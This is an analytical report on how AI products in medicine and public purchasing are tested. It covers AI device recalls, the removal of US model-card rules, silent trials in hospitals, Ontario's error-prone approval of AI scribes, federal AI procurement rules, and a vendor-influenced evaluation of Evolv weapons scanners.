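In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues studied 950 devices to see whether weak evidence leads to problems later. Sixty of the devices (6%) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with little or no clinical validation. This association has other possible explanations. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than nine-tenths of the recalls, perhaps because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. Many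 recalls also concern the scanner or monitor that contains the AI, and Muehlematter and colleagues concluded that only a few of the recalls they examined might have involved the AI itself. The recall data suggest that problems surface early, which is a reason to watch a new device closely in its first year, but they are much weaker evidence that publishing a validation study would have prevented the recalls.

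### The disclosure rule and its removal

Disclosure has been the main federal safeguard for models that escape FDA review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record systems. More than 96% of hospitals use a certified system, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC's HTI-1 rule required vendors of these systems to disclose facts about any predictive model they supplied by the end of 2024. The rule's definition of a predictive model covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, including both neural networks and simple regressions like Epic's first sepsis model.

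Vendors had to give users 31 facts about each model, which together became known as a "model card". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including who developed and funded the model, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and what data the developer trained and tested it on. The card also had to cover the model's validation, performance and upkeep, and vendors had to manage the model's risks. But the rule set no minimum accuracy, and nobody outside the company had to reproduce the figures. A hospital could learn from a card that a vendor had tested its model only on its own customers' old records, but the hospital had to decide whether that was good enough.

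In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards and removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, in a proposal summarised in its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still abolishes the cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it also removes vendors' duties to manage risk and keep the information up to date. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress. As of early December 2026, the disclosure duty therefore remains in force for about three more weeks.

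ONC argues for removing the model cards on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that compliance discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC also regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and for civil rights law. The health department puts the savings at $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. That figure covers every change in the rule, so it does not isolate the cost of the model cards.

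Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to nutrition labels. Some commenters argued that the cards were meant for hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams, who decide whether to deploy a tool. If they are right, counting how often doctors open the cards on the ward doesn't show whether the cards are useful to their intended readers. ONC's stronger point is that nobody had demonstrated a clinical benefit, though vendors had been required to provide the cards for only about a year when it proposed removing them.

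The FDA and civil rights law do not fill the gap either. The FDA does not review software that meets the four conditions. Since May 2025, the civil rights rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from the tools they use in care, but using a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone would not break the rule.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a single rural hospital buying from a dominant vendor has little leverage. The post also urges hospitals to record how often staff overrule a model, and cites a Medicare pilot in Texas as an example. AI approved 62% of requests for treatment there, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they approved 22 of every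 38 requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because officials kept records and a campaign group sued for them.

### How many hospitals test their models

Many hospitals report testing their predictive models, but the reports give little information about the quality of that testing. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

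In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems, according to a federal brief from ONC. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% evaluated at least some for bias. Fewer evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
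| For bias | 44% | 57% |

In 2024, only about 3% of respondents said their hospital had not evaluated its models for accuracy, but another 15% did not know. The respondent was usually the chief information officer or whoever knew most about the hospital's technology. If the hospitals in that 15% did test their models, someone who would be expected to know about the testing did not.

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, those that were small, rural, independent or government-owned were less likely to test their models, as were those that did not use the market leader's record system. These hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all. Only 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a larger group. Untested models are therefore less common than the testing gap alone would suggest.

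These figures are probably too high. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and although ONC adjusted for size, ownership and similar traits, it could not adjust for how seriously each hospital takes testing. A hospital could also report an evaluation whether it had run a study like Michigan's or only held a meeting about the vendor's slides. ONC found that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their record-system vendor, which is usually the source of such slides.

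Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 papers chosen from more than 43,000 search results. Few reported tests on new patients or at outside hospitals. Only 13 (4.7%) recorded any effect on how staff worked, and 20 (7.3%) broke results down by patient group. Their keyword filters favoured trials, reviews and studies of models in use, so such evidence may well be even rarer in the wider literature. The review cannot show how much testing hospitals do, because they leave much of it unpublished.

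### How a silent trial works

A hospital can test how a model will perform on its own wards by running a silent trial, in which the model processes live patient data but staff do not see its scores. Old records include laboratory results and corrections that reached the system hours late, whereas a model running live has only the data that has arrived so far. Because nobody acts on the scores during the trial, the alerts cannot change the outcomes they predict.

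Suppose a hospital is considering a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Before the hospital uses it, the testing team writes down what counts as deterioration, how early a warning must come to be useful, and which results would make the team reject the model. If the team doesn't set a pass mark in advance, it can talk itself into accepting almost any result after spending months on the product.

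The technicians then connect the model to the live records and store each score with the time and the data used to compute it. They first check for ordinary faults, such as a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit when the model requires Celsius, or a laboratory whose results never arrive. Such faults can cause a model that did well elsewhere to fail, and no outside study would reveal them.

After six months the hospital has scores for 10,000 stays, and patients deteriorated in 400 of them (4%). Reviewers who haven't seen the scores confirm the outcomes. The team calculates the AUROC and calibration, then repeats the analysis using only scores from before doctors began treatment, the check that exposed problems with Epic's first model. It also compares results across wards and patient groups.

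Next the team chooses an alert threshold by working out what each option would have meant for staff.

| Threshold | Deteriorating patients caught | False alarms | Alerts that were right | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 320 (80%) | 1,920 | 14% | 12.4 |
| Middle | 240 (60%) | 768 | 24% | 5.6 |
| High | 140 (35%) | 192 | 42% | 1.8 |

If the hospital's emergency team can answer only six extra calls a day, the low threshold would produce too many, however many patients it would catch. The middle threshold would keep calls within that limit but miss 160 of the 400 patients. Because the team picked this threshold after seeing the results, it should test the choice on another month or two of patients before deciding whether to use the model, have it retrained or turn it down.

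A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help patients, because staff don't see them. It also raises an ethical problem, because the model may correctly flag a patient staff have overlooked while the hospital keeps the warning hidden. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows whether the scores are any good, and that patients receive the same care as before. That defence weakens as evidence for the model grows, so the hospital should set an end date at the start. A silent trial is also much easier to run before staff depend on a model, as the hospitals still using Epic's first version found.

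The largest obstacle for small hospitals is having too few patients, which money and trained staff would not solve. With 400 deteriorating patients, the 95% range around a measured sensitivity of 60% runs from about 55% to 65%. A rural hospital might see 20 such patients a year. If the model caught 12 of them, the measured sensitivity would again be 60%, but the range would run from about 36% to 81%, too wide to tell a poor model from an excellent one. The hospital would need ten years to collect the 200 cases suggested as a minimum for checking calibration.

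### Shared assurance laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues, 2024) proposed shared laboratories, run as public-private partnerships, that would test models on data from many places and report how they performed for different groups of patients. Several co-authors belonged to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The co-authors also included Micky Tripathi, then head of ONC, and Troy Tazbaz, then the FDA's director of digital health.

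Some Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 because they feared that the FDA would hand part of its job to CHAI, where large technology companies and leading hospitals could judge the products of smaller rivals. That autumn, CHAI published a draft certification scheme that would have required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. The objection is still serious, because the organisations with enough data and expertise to run a laboratory often develop or sell models themselves. Federal support faded after the change of administration in 2025, when health officials publicly distanced themselves from CHAI.

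So far, the plan has produced mostly documents rather than laboratories. CHAI wrote its own model card, which hospitals can still ask vendors to complete once the federal requirement ends. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance advises hospitals to validate and monitor the tools they use, but it is voluntary.

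Another objection to central laboratories is that their results may not hold at a particular hospital. Youssef and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that a model's performance depends so much on place and time that each hospital should test it repeatedly. Shah co-authored both that paper and the laboratory proposal. The two positions are compatible because shared and local tests catch different faults.

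Two of Epic's models show the difference between shared and local testing. A single shared test before release would probably have exposed the overstated figure for Epic's first sepsis model, sparing hundreds of hospitals from having to discover it separately. A laboratory would probably have passed Epic's Deterioration Index, because its figure held up on average. Hospitals where it performed badly could have found this out beforehand only by testing it locally.

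Requiring every hospital to fully validate every model would be wasteful, and the smallest hospitals could not get a clear answer anyway. A shared test could establish whether the vendor's claim holds at all, including whether the model's warnings come before doctors act. Each hospital would then check its own data connections, alert volume and threshold, which takes far fewer patients than estimating accuracy. Small hospitals with similar patients could pool their results. Ten hospitals with 20 cases a year each would have 200 after one year. Each could run the same test program on site and share only the counts, without sending patient records to a laboratory. Epic released free software for this kind of local testing in 2024.

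Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same model, which local retraining complicates. A small hospital may take years to accumulate as many patient encounters as Epic recommends for retraining its second sepsis model. Larger hospitals that retrain the model each end up with a slightly different version, so a laboratory's report on one version would be only indirect evidence about the others.

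## Can public buyers test an AI product before they approve it?

A government that approves a product for thousands of users can test it once for all of them, including small clinics that could never test it themselves. The Canadian province of Ontario had that chance with AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's note. A participant at a meeting summarised in C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) observed that scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices. The purchase was therefore the main point at which anyone would check them.

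Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribe vendors in April 2025. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy from its list but can also use other products. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes in detail how the agency tested the scribes and what it did with the results.

### Two conversations and twenty scribes

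Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their AI scribes and returned the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked whether each note was accurate and complete.

All 20 vendors that won approval had made errors.

- Nine scribes invented content, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned.
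- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of them did so in both.

Published accounts disagree about the omissions because a chart in the audit shows only six of the 17 AI scribes that left out key mental health details. The C.D. Howe Institute, for instance, reports that 30% of vendors omitted details, but 85% did so at least once. If those six scribes failed on both notes and the other eleven failed on one, the details were missing from 23 of the 40 notes.

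These results don't show that scribes write worse notes than doctors, because nobody asked a doctor to write up the same two recordings. Doctors also forget things and write down the wrong drug.

The test also could not have shown that any scribe was good. If a scribe had produced two perfect notes, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would still have been about 78%, using the exact formula behind the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/2). A scribe that gets three notes in four wrong would pass such a test about one time in sixteen. Two conversations can expose a product that fails constantly, but they are too few to show that one is reliable enough to use with patients. Supply Ontario's test did expose problems, but the agency still approved the products.

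The vendors also produced their notes offline, with no evaluator watching. A vendor could have run each recording ten times and sent in the best result, which would still be "unedited". If a scribe writes a clean note one time in five, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one clean note. The Auditor General reported that the agency had no way to tell whether vendors had done this, but did not report that any had. If a vendor did pick its best attempts, its scribe makes even more errors in daily use than the test recorded.

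A larger test is possible. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but settled on a wrist brace, and a scribe recorded that the splint was fitted. If a scribe made no errors in 142 varied consultations, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 2%.

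### How the scoring worked

Bidders first had to declare that their scribes met a list of mandatory requirements, including comprehensive notes and adequate security. Those that did moved to a second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points. Approval required 371 points, or 70%.

| Criterion | Points available | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
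| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security controls | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor whose notes earned nothing for accuracy could still get 510 points, or 96%. It could also score zero for security and for bias controls and reach 407, well above the pass mark. The average approved vendor scored 405, so it would have passed even without its 12 points for accuracy.

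By contrast, a vendor with no presence in Ontario could score at most 371, exactly the pass mark, so it would have needed full marks on everything else to pass. A presence in the province therefore mattered far more to approval than recording the correct drug.

The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to security, bias and accuracy, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these matters appropriate weight. This defence is weak because vendors met the mandatory requirements by declaring that they met them, so those requirements couldn't separate good products from bad ones, however much weight they carried.

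Still, the agency may have conceded the more important point when it accepted minimum scores. With a pass mark of 70%, a vendor can score zero on any criterion worth less than 30% and still pass. Even if accuracy had been worth 25% instead of 4%, a vendor whose notes earned no points for accuracy could have passed. A minimum score for accuracy would have ruled that vendor out, whatever the weight. However, in its reply, Supply Ontario presents the new minimums as a way to emphasise security and privacy, and does not mention accuracy. The agency also agreed to require bias test results in future AI purchases and to "consider" live demonstrations.

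### Relying on the vendor's word

The agency took much else on trust. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five supplied no assessment of privacy risks and security threats. The evaluators relied solely on the vendors' confirmation that patient data stays in Canada. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, written by two Ontario doctors who use scribes, treats this reliance on self-reporting as a more significant finding than the invented content.

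The two doctors point out that the province had assured physicians that approved scribes met its requirements for clinical functions, privacy and secure storage. The page for buyers, Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, still says vendors "were required to provide" at least one recognised security certification. According to the audit, bidders could instead give a date by which they would have the documents. An approval list can turn vendors' untested claims into an official claim, which is more persuasive because doctors assume that somebody has checked.

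Journalists Giancola and Vescera found another warning sign using public sources. They report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked* that the website of one approved scribe, ADGScribe, carried glowing testimonials from two doctors who don't appear to exist. Neither name was in the physician registers they searched across Canada, and the same portraits appeared elsewhere online under other names. The company did not answer their questions. A buyer can check references at little cost before paying anyone to design a test.

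Ontario had a similar problem with a service that checks identity by matching a live video of a person's face. The vendor's own 2022 test report described its sample of 214 people as "too small" and not diverse enough, and a 2023 test of the service's defences against fake faces covered only people aged 18–30 and 51–70. The ministry buying the service did not challenge either report. If a tenth of the 214 people, about 21, belonged to a minority group and the service recognised all of them, it could still be failing up to 13% of that group. The ministry has since said it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with a more diverse set of users and offering an in-person alternative.

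### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told The Canadian Press that practitioners always review the notes before making a decision, and that the errors had occurred only in testing. He also said doctors using scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week. According to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, the Auditor General, Shelley Spence, replied that her own doctor had used a scribe during a recent visit. About 5,000 physicians in the province were using scribes by June 2026, and the health minister's office knew of no reports of harm to patients.

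Review by doctors is a safeguard, but it catches some errors better than others. A doctor who has just prescribed one drug will probably notice if the note lists a different one. The same doctor is less likely to notice that the note leaves out the patient's mention of sleeping badly and feeling hopeless, because nothing on the page prompts the doctor to remember it. Omissions of this kind were the most common error in the test. Doctors had guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. A careful review also uses up some of the time the scribe saves.

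The absence of reported harm is evidence against frequent, obvious injuries, but only weak evidence against subtler ones. If a detail missing from a note in March delays a diagnosis in September, the patient and the next doctor are unlikely to trace the delay to the scribe.

According to the C.D. Howe Institute, a separate national programme offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence for an AI scribe, and an independent evaluation found that roughly 90% of clinicians considered their scribe valuable and three-quarters saved time. Outside advisers took part in the programme's vendor testing and live demonstrations. But the evaluation results the institute cites are clinicians' opinions, and clinicians who don't notice that a scribe has left something out won't count it against the product.

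The best argument for approving imperfect scribes is that doctors would otherwise use unvetted products. In September 2024, before the approved list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital and sent notes to current and former staff. If Supply Ontario had rejected every scribe that made an error, its list would have been empty. But it could have given vendors temporary approval, published the error counts so that doctors knew what to look for, and required a better result within six months.

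### Testing in US federal purchases

Ontario's difficulties are common among public buyers. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they can't show how often problems occur across the government. But officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, described trouble with testing and a shortage of experts.

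Officials buying software to help decide veterans' benefit claims struggled to write criteria for comparing bids because they lacked technical expertise. The same lack of expertise makes it hard for a buyer to judge whether a vendor's own test was fair. NIST officials said that no well-defined, universal AI test exists, because the products vary so much. Each buyer therefore needs someone who can design a test for the specific job the product will do.

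An agency that buys in a hurry can lose the chance to test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, it bought the software through an existing contract, whose terms did not let it require the vendor to run tests after the award. But the usual process can be too slow. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the vendor has probably replaced the version it first offered.

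Some agencies have found a compromise. The managers of Maven, a military project that picks out possible targets in aerial and satellite images, used small contracts with several vendors to test their products before committing to a larger purchase. They had learned the value of this from their early contracts, which contained no clear requirements for the AI and so left them unable to hold vendors to account for what they delivered.

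Veterans Affairs also abandoned a tool before putting it into regular use. The software, made by SoKat, scanned veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials retired it in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on what they already had to justify the extra cost. A test of accuracy alone might not have shown this. The officials did not record any lessons, even though the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention.

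FEMA made the same mistake with software that judged storm damage from aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model confused types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues. FEMA renewed the contract for another year before eventually retiring the tool. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons, and all four agreed to start. Until they do, each buyer may have to pay to discover faults that another office already knows about.

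### Federal rules on testing

White House budget office memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, has applied to new federal AI purchases since the end of September 2025 (Vought, 2025). It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with some AI in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

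Before awarding a contract, agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable", so an agency without data scientists can argue that testing is not practicable. Agencies should also seek demonstrations in conditions close to those of actual use. GAO, however, lists testing before award among the steps that the memorandum only encourages.

M-25-22's rule on hidden data is stricter, but it appears among the terms for monitoring a product already under contract. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data that it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as close as possible to what the system will encounter in use. The memo does not clearly require hidden data for testing bids. An agency could still use it then, and this would make sense because a bidder has the most to gain from a flattering result.

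Agencies may also let the vendor do the testing, provided they monitor it closely and get results detailed enough that, if practicable, someone else could verify or reproduce them. Contracts must not prevent an agency from sharing test results internally. Colleagues in the same agency can therefore be shown the results, but a state hospital considering the same product may never see them.

Vought encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version of their software, and restore the old version if the new one falls short. Vought also says agencies should consider requiring notice of new features and, where practicable, decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. These measures are sensible, but an agency can leave all of them out.

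On 19 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, announced a partnership with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that could ease the shortage of experts. The center will help GSA test advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and try products in real federal work. The testing supports USAi, a platform where federal staff can use chatbots from several companies. GSA and NIST also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

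A central team like this can run the same tests on each new version of a model. GSA officials say they need this to judge whether an upgrade justifies its often much higher price. The team can help less with buying specialised products. A checklist can remind a benefits office to test its software on old claims, but someone in that office still has to pick the claims and decide what the right answers were.

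### When the vendor fails

A product test would also have missed the main risk in a Los Angeles school contract, which was that the vendor would fail. In March 2024 the city's school district introduced Ed, a chatbot for students, with plans to start in its 100 lowest-performing schools, according to LA School Report. The vendor was AllHere, a Boston start-up with about 50 employees, and the contract was worth $6 million, as Futurism reports. Three months later AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and its chief executive had left. The district dropped the company after paying it $3 million, according to Fortune (2026), and AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024.

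Prosecutors have since charged the founder with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million (Fittes, *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*, 2024). She has pleaded not guilty (Education Week, 2026). In February 2026, the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent in an investigation apparently linked to the contract (CalMatters, *L.A. Unified superintendent resigns amid FBI probe into chatbot contract*, 2026). He resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing and has not been charged (Talk 650 KSTE, *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent*, 2026).

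Even a flawless chatbot would have been a poor purchase from a company about to run out of money. A school district can ask for audited accounts and call the vendor's other customers. But if the allegations are true, AllHere deceived investors with millions of dollars at stake, so a district might have missed the problem too. Contract terms can limit the damage even if nobody spots the warning signs. Los Angeles had paid only about half the price when AllHere collapsed, and the district says the money was for services it had received. A buyer can also insist on getting its data back and having a way to carry on if the service stops.

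### Designing a purchasing test

Suppose a province wants to buy AI scribes again and test them properly. Before seeing any results, its evaluators write down what counts as a serious error, for example one that could lead the next doctor to treat the patient differently. They also decide that a scribe passes only if fewer than 5% of its notes contain a serious error. They make accuracy a condition of approval, so a vendor can't offset a failure with points for having a local office. To check whether 5% is reasonable, they could have several doctors write notes from a sample of the recordings and mark those notes in the same way.

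Next they record new consultations with actors, and include strong accents, interruptions and doctors who change their minds. The recordings have to differ from one another, or they will not count as independent trials. The vendors never receive the recordings in advance. For the same reason, a school buying weapons scanners would bring its own test objects instead of using the vendor's.

The number of recordings determines how reliable the result is. The table compares a good scribe, which makes serious errors in 2% of its notes, with a poor one, which makes them in 5%.

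| Consultations | Serious errors allowed | Chance that the good scribe passes | Chance that the poor scribe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 96% | 90% |
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 5% |
| 311 | 9 | 90% | 5% |

A test of two consultations barely distinguishes the products. A test of 59 protects the province from the poor scribe but would reject the good one more than two times in three. A test that is fair to both sides takes about 300 consultations.

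If checking a note takes ten minutes, 311 notes take about 52 hours per vendor, or roughly 1,040 hours for 20 vendors. That is about 12 minutes for each of the 5,000 Ontario physicians who use scribes, much less than they would need to test the products themselves. Bad products take less time to reject because evaluators can stop at the tenth serious error. If a scribe makes serious errors in half its notes, they would usually reject it after about 20 notes.

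The evaluators should open an ordinary customer account and run the recordings themselves, once each. That way they test the version doctors will get, and the vendor cannot pick its best attempt or prepare a special model. They should also record the version number, the note template and the settings. The people who mark the notes should not know which vendor produced them.

An approval based on this test covers only the version tested. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance, and the province should keep making new recordings, because the vendor's servers have now processed the old ones. Checking 30 new consultations each quarter would be a cheap way to detect a rise in serious errors. If the rate had risen to 10%, the check would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Even the good scribe would make at least one serious error in 45% of these checks, so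 the province should respond to a single error with a full retest instead of a cancellation.

If the product fails the retest, the vendor should have to restore the version that passed within a fixed number of days. If the vendor can't, the province should be able to remove the product from the approved list, and doctors should be able to leave without paying for the rest of their licences. Doctors can only use that right if they can take their notes with them. Supply Ontario's criteria do call for clinicians to keep access to their data and to be able to switch smoothly to another provider, even if the vendor shuts its product down.

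## Can a test be independent when the vendor pays for it?

A buyer that cannot run its own test can look for one run by someone else. Schools and stadiums considering weapons scanners from Evolv Technologies could read a report in which a university centre gave the product 2.84 out of 3. The public report didn't mention that the scanner had missed 42% of large knives, or that Evolv had paid for the test.

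### Evolv's claims

Evolv's main product, Evolv Express, is a walk-through scanner. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, according to Ferguson (2024) in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Machine-learning software then classifies each object as a weapon or harmless. Evolv told customers that people could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets.

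In 2021 Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said the company had digital signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage until October 2022. According to the FTC, the company also claimed that its scanner was faster and more accurate than a metal detector, ignored harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70%.

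Together, these claims implied that the usual trade-off between missed cases and false alarms did not apply. In a school, false alarms require more staff to search students carrying binders and water bottles.

Schools came to make up half of Evolv's business, with scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states. The digital-rights group EFF puts a typical contract at tens of thousands of dollars a year, about five times the cost of traditional metal detectors.

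### The test in Columbus

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) is part of the University of Southern Mississippi, a public university. In its "operational exercises", security professionals watch a product at a real event and rate it against a list of criteria. NCS4 then publishes a report to help venue managers decide what to buy. It tested Evolv Express in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021 and in March 2022 published its report, which included the average score of 2.84.

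NCS4 also produced a private report, in which the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. It missed them in 10 of 24 walkthroughs (42%) but detected almost all guns. Some later accounts mistakenly give 42% as the share of knives detected. The correct figure is 58%.

Twenty-four walkthroughs are too few to measure a miss rate precisely, so the 95% confidence interval around 42% is wide, from about 22% to 63%. But they were enough to expose a serious problem. A single miss disproves a claim to detect all weapons, and if the scanner missed only 10% of large knives, a test of this size would produce ten or more misses about once in 20,000 tries.

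The public score hid the knife result because it was an average. According to IPVM, a trade publication that covers security equipment, the private report rated detection of eight weapon categories separately, while the public report gave only their average, 2.7. If the knife rating was 1.3, the other seven averaged 2.9. Even a zero for knives would have left the overall average at about 2.5.

The overall score also gave knife detection no more weight than trivial features, such as whether a tablet displays an icon when it loses its connection. Ontario's scoring of AI scribes had a similar flaw. NCS4 set no minimum detection rate for knives, although its requirements usually include one. It also did not test the scanner on large harmless objects such as laptops, which cause false alarms that schools would have needed to know about.

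### Payment, design and editing

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of emails and documents. A draft agreement names Evolv as the "sponsor" of the test for a fixed price, which two sources put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The NCS4 director in charge of the test had invited Evolv to sponsor a conference. The public report mentioned none of this, and Evolv described NCS4 as a "fully independent third party".

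Evolv also had a large part in choosing what NCS4 tested. NCS4 sent the company a template for the test criteria in July 2021. Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later and the final version the day before the test. When NCS4 asked for additions, it suggested features that Evolv often showed in demonstrations. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to Evolv's test design.

In December 2021 an Evolv executive told NCS4 that the results appeared "lower than expected". The report then went through at least 14 drafts and lost more than half its pages. An Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". The public report also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers". The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete another low score, for the scanner's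 audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it.

Evolv replied that it had only commented and asked questions, as vendors normally do in these exercises, and had never requested changes to scores. The marketing chief's email contradicts the claim about scores. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It said it had kept the details from the public because they would give attackers a "blueprint", and that customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement.

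NCS4 said Evolv had made no direct edits, because NCS4 kept the original documents and used tracked changes only to collect feedback. It said the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. This may be true, but the public report still omitted the findings Evolv had struck out. NCS4 also said its reports record observations and are neither research nor "a validation of capabilities", but Evolv had promoted the report as "third party validation".

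### How the results became public

Evolv had refused to let IPVM test the scanner, so IPVM requested records from the university, which had to answer because it was a public body. The university released the private report by mistake, according to WCNC Charlotte, a North Carolina television station. IPVM shared the documents with BBC News, which reported the results in 2022. IPVM would have had no right to request the emails if Evolv had hired a private laboratory, and the knife figures might have stayed secret if the university had been more careful. IPVM also needed lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union to defend it against legal threats over its reporting.

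Meanwhile, schools were buying scanners. Columbus City Schools, in the city where NCS4 ran the test, told reporters it had not received the private report before its purchase. In March 2022, the month NCS4 published its score, the school board in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on scanners for 13 schools.

On 31 October 2022, a student at Utica's Proctor High School stabbed another student several times with a large knife. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* cites a source who had seen security footage of the attacker passing through the scanners. The district replaced that school's scanners with ten metal detectors but could not afford to replace those in its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives after receiving reports about them, and the students said they had walked straight through the scanners. Evolv did not answer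 when the BBC asked whether it had told schools about the knife results.

Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage to "Safe Zones" and later to "Safer Zones", though it told WCNC Charlotte that criticism had not prompted the change. It also said it had improved the scanner since the 2021 test.

Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools, which had spent about $16.5 million with Evolv, defended the company as open about the scanner's limits. The district had found 31 guns on its campuses in 2021–22 and three in the part of the next school year that the station covered. Scanners may well deter students from bringing guns, but the drop could also mean that more guns went undetected, since these are counts of guns found and the district had switched from random searches to scanning.

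### The New York subway trial

In March 2024, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a trial of weapons scanners in the subway. Fortune (2024) noted that Evolv, the scanners' maker, already faced accusations of doctoring test results. Police ran the trial that summer at 20 stations over 30 days. They released the figures in a four-sentence statement, which ABC News reported in *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

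- The scanners performed 2,749 scans.
- They raised 118 false alarms, or 4.3% of scans.
- They found 12 knives and no guns.

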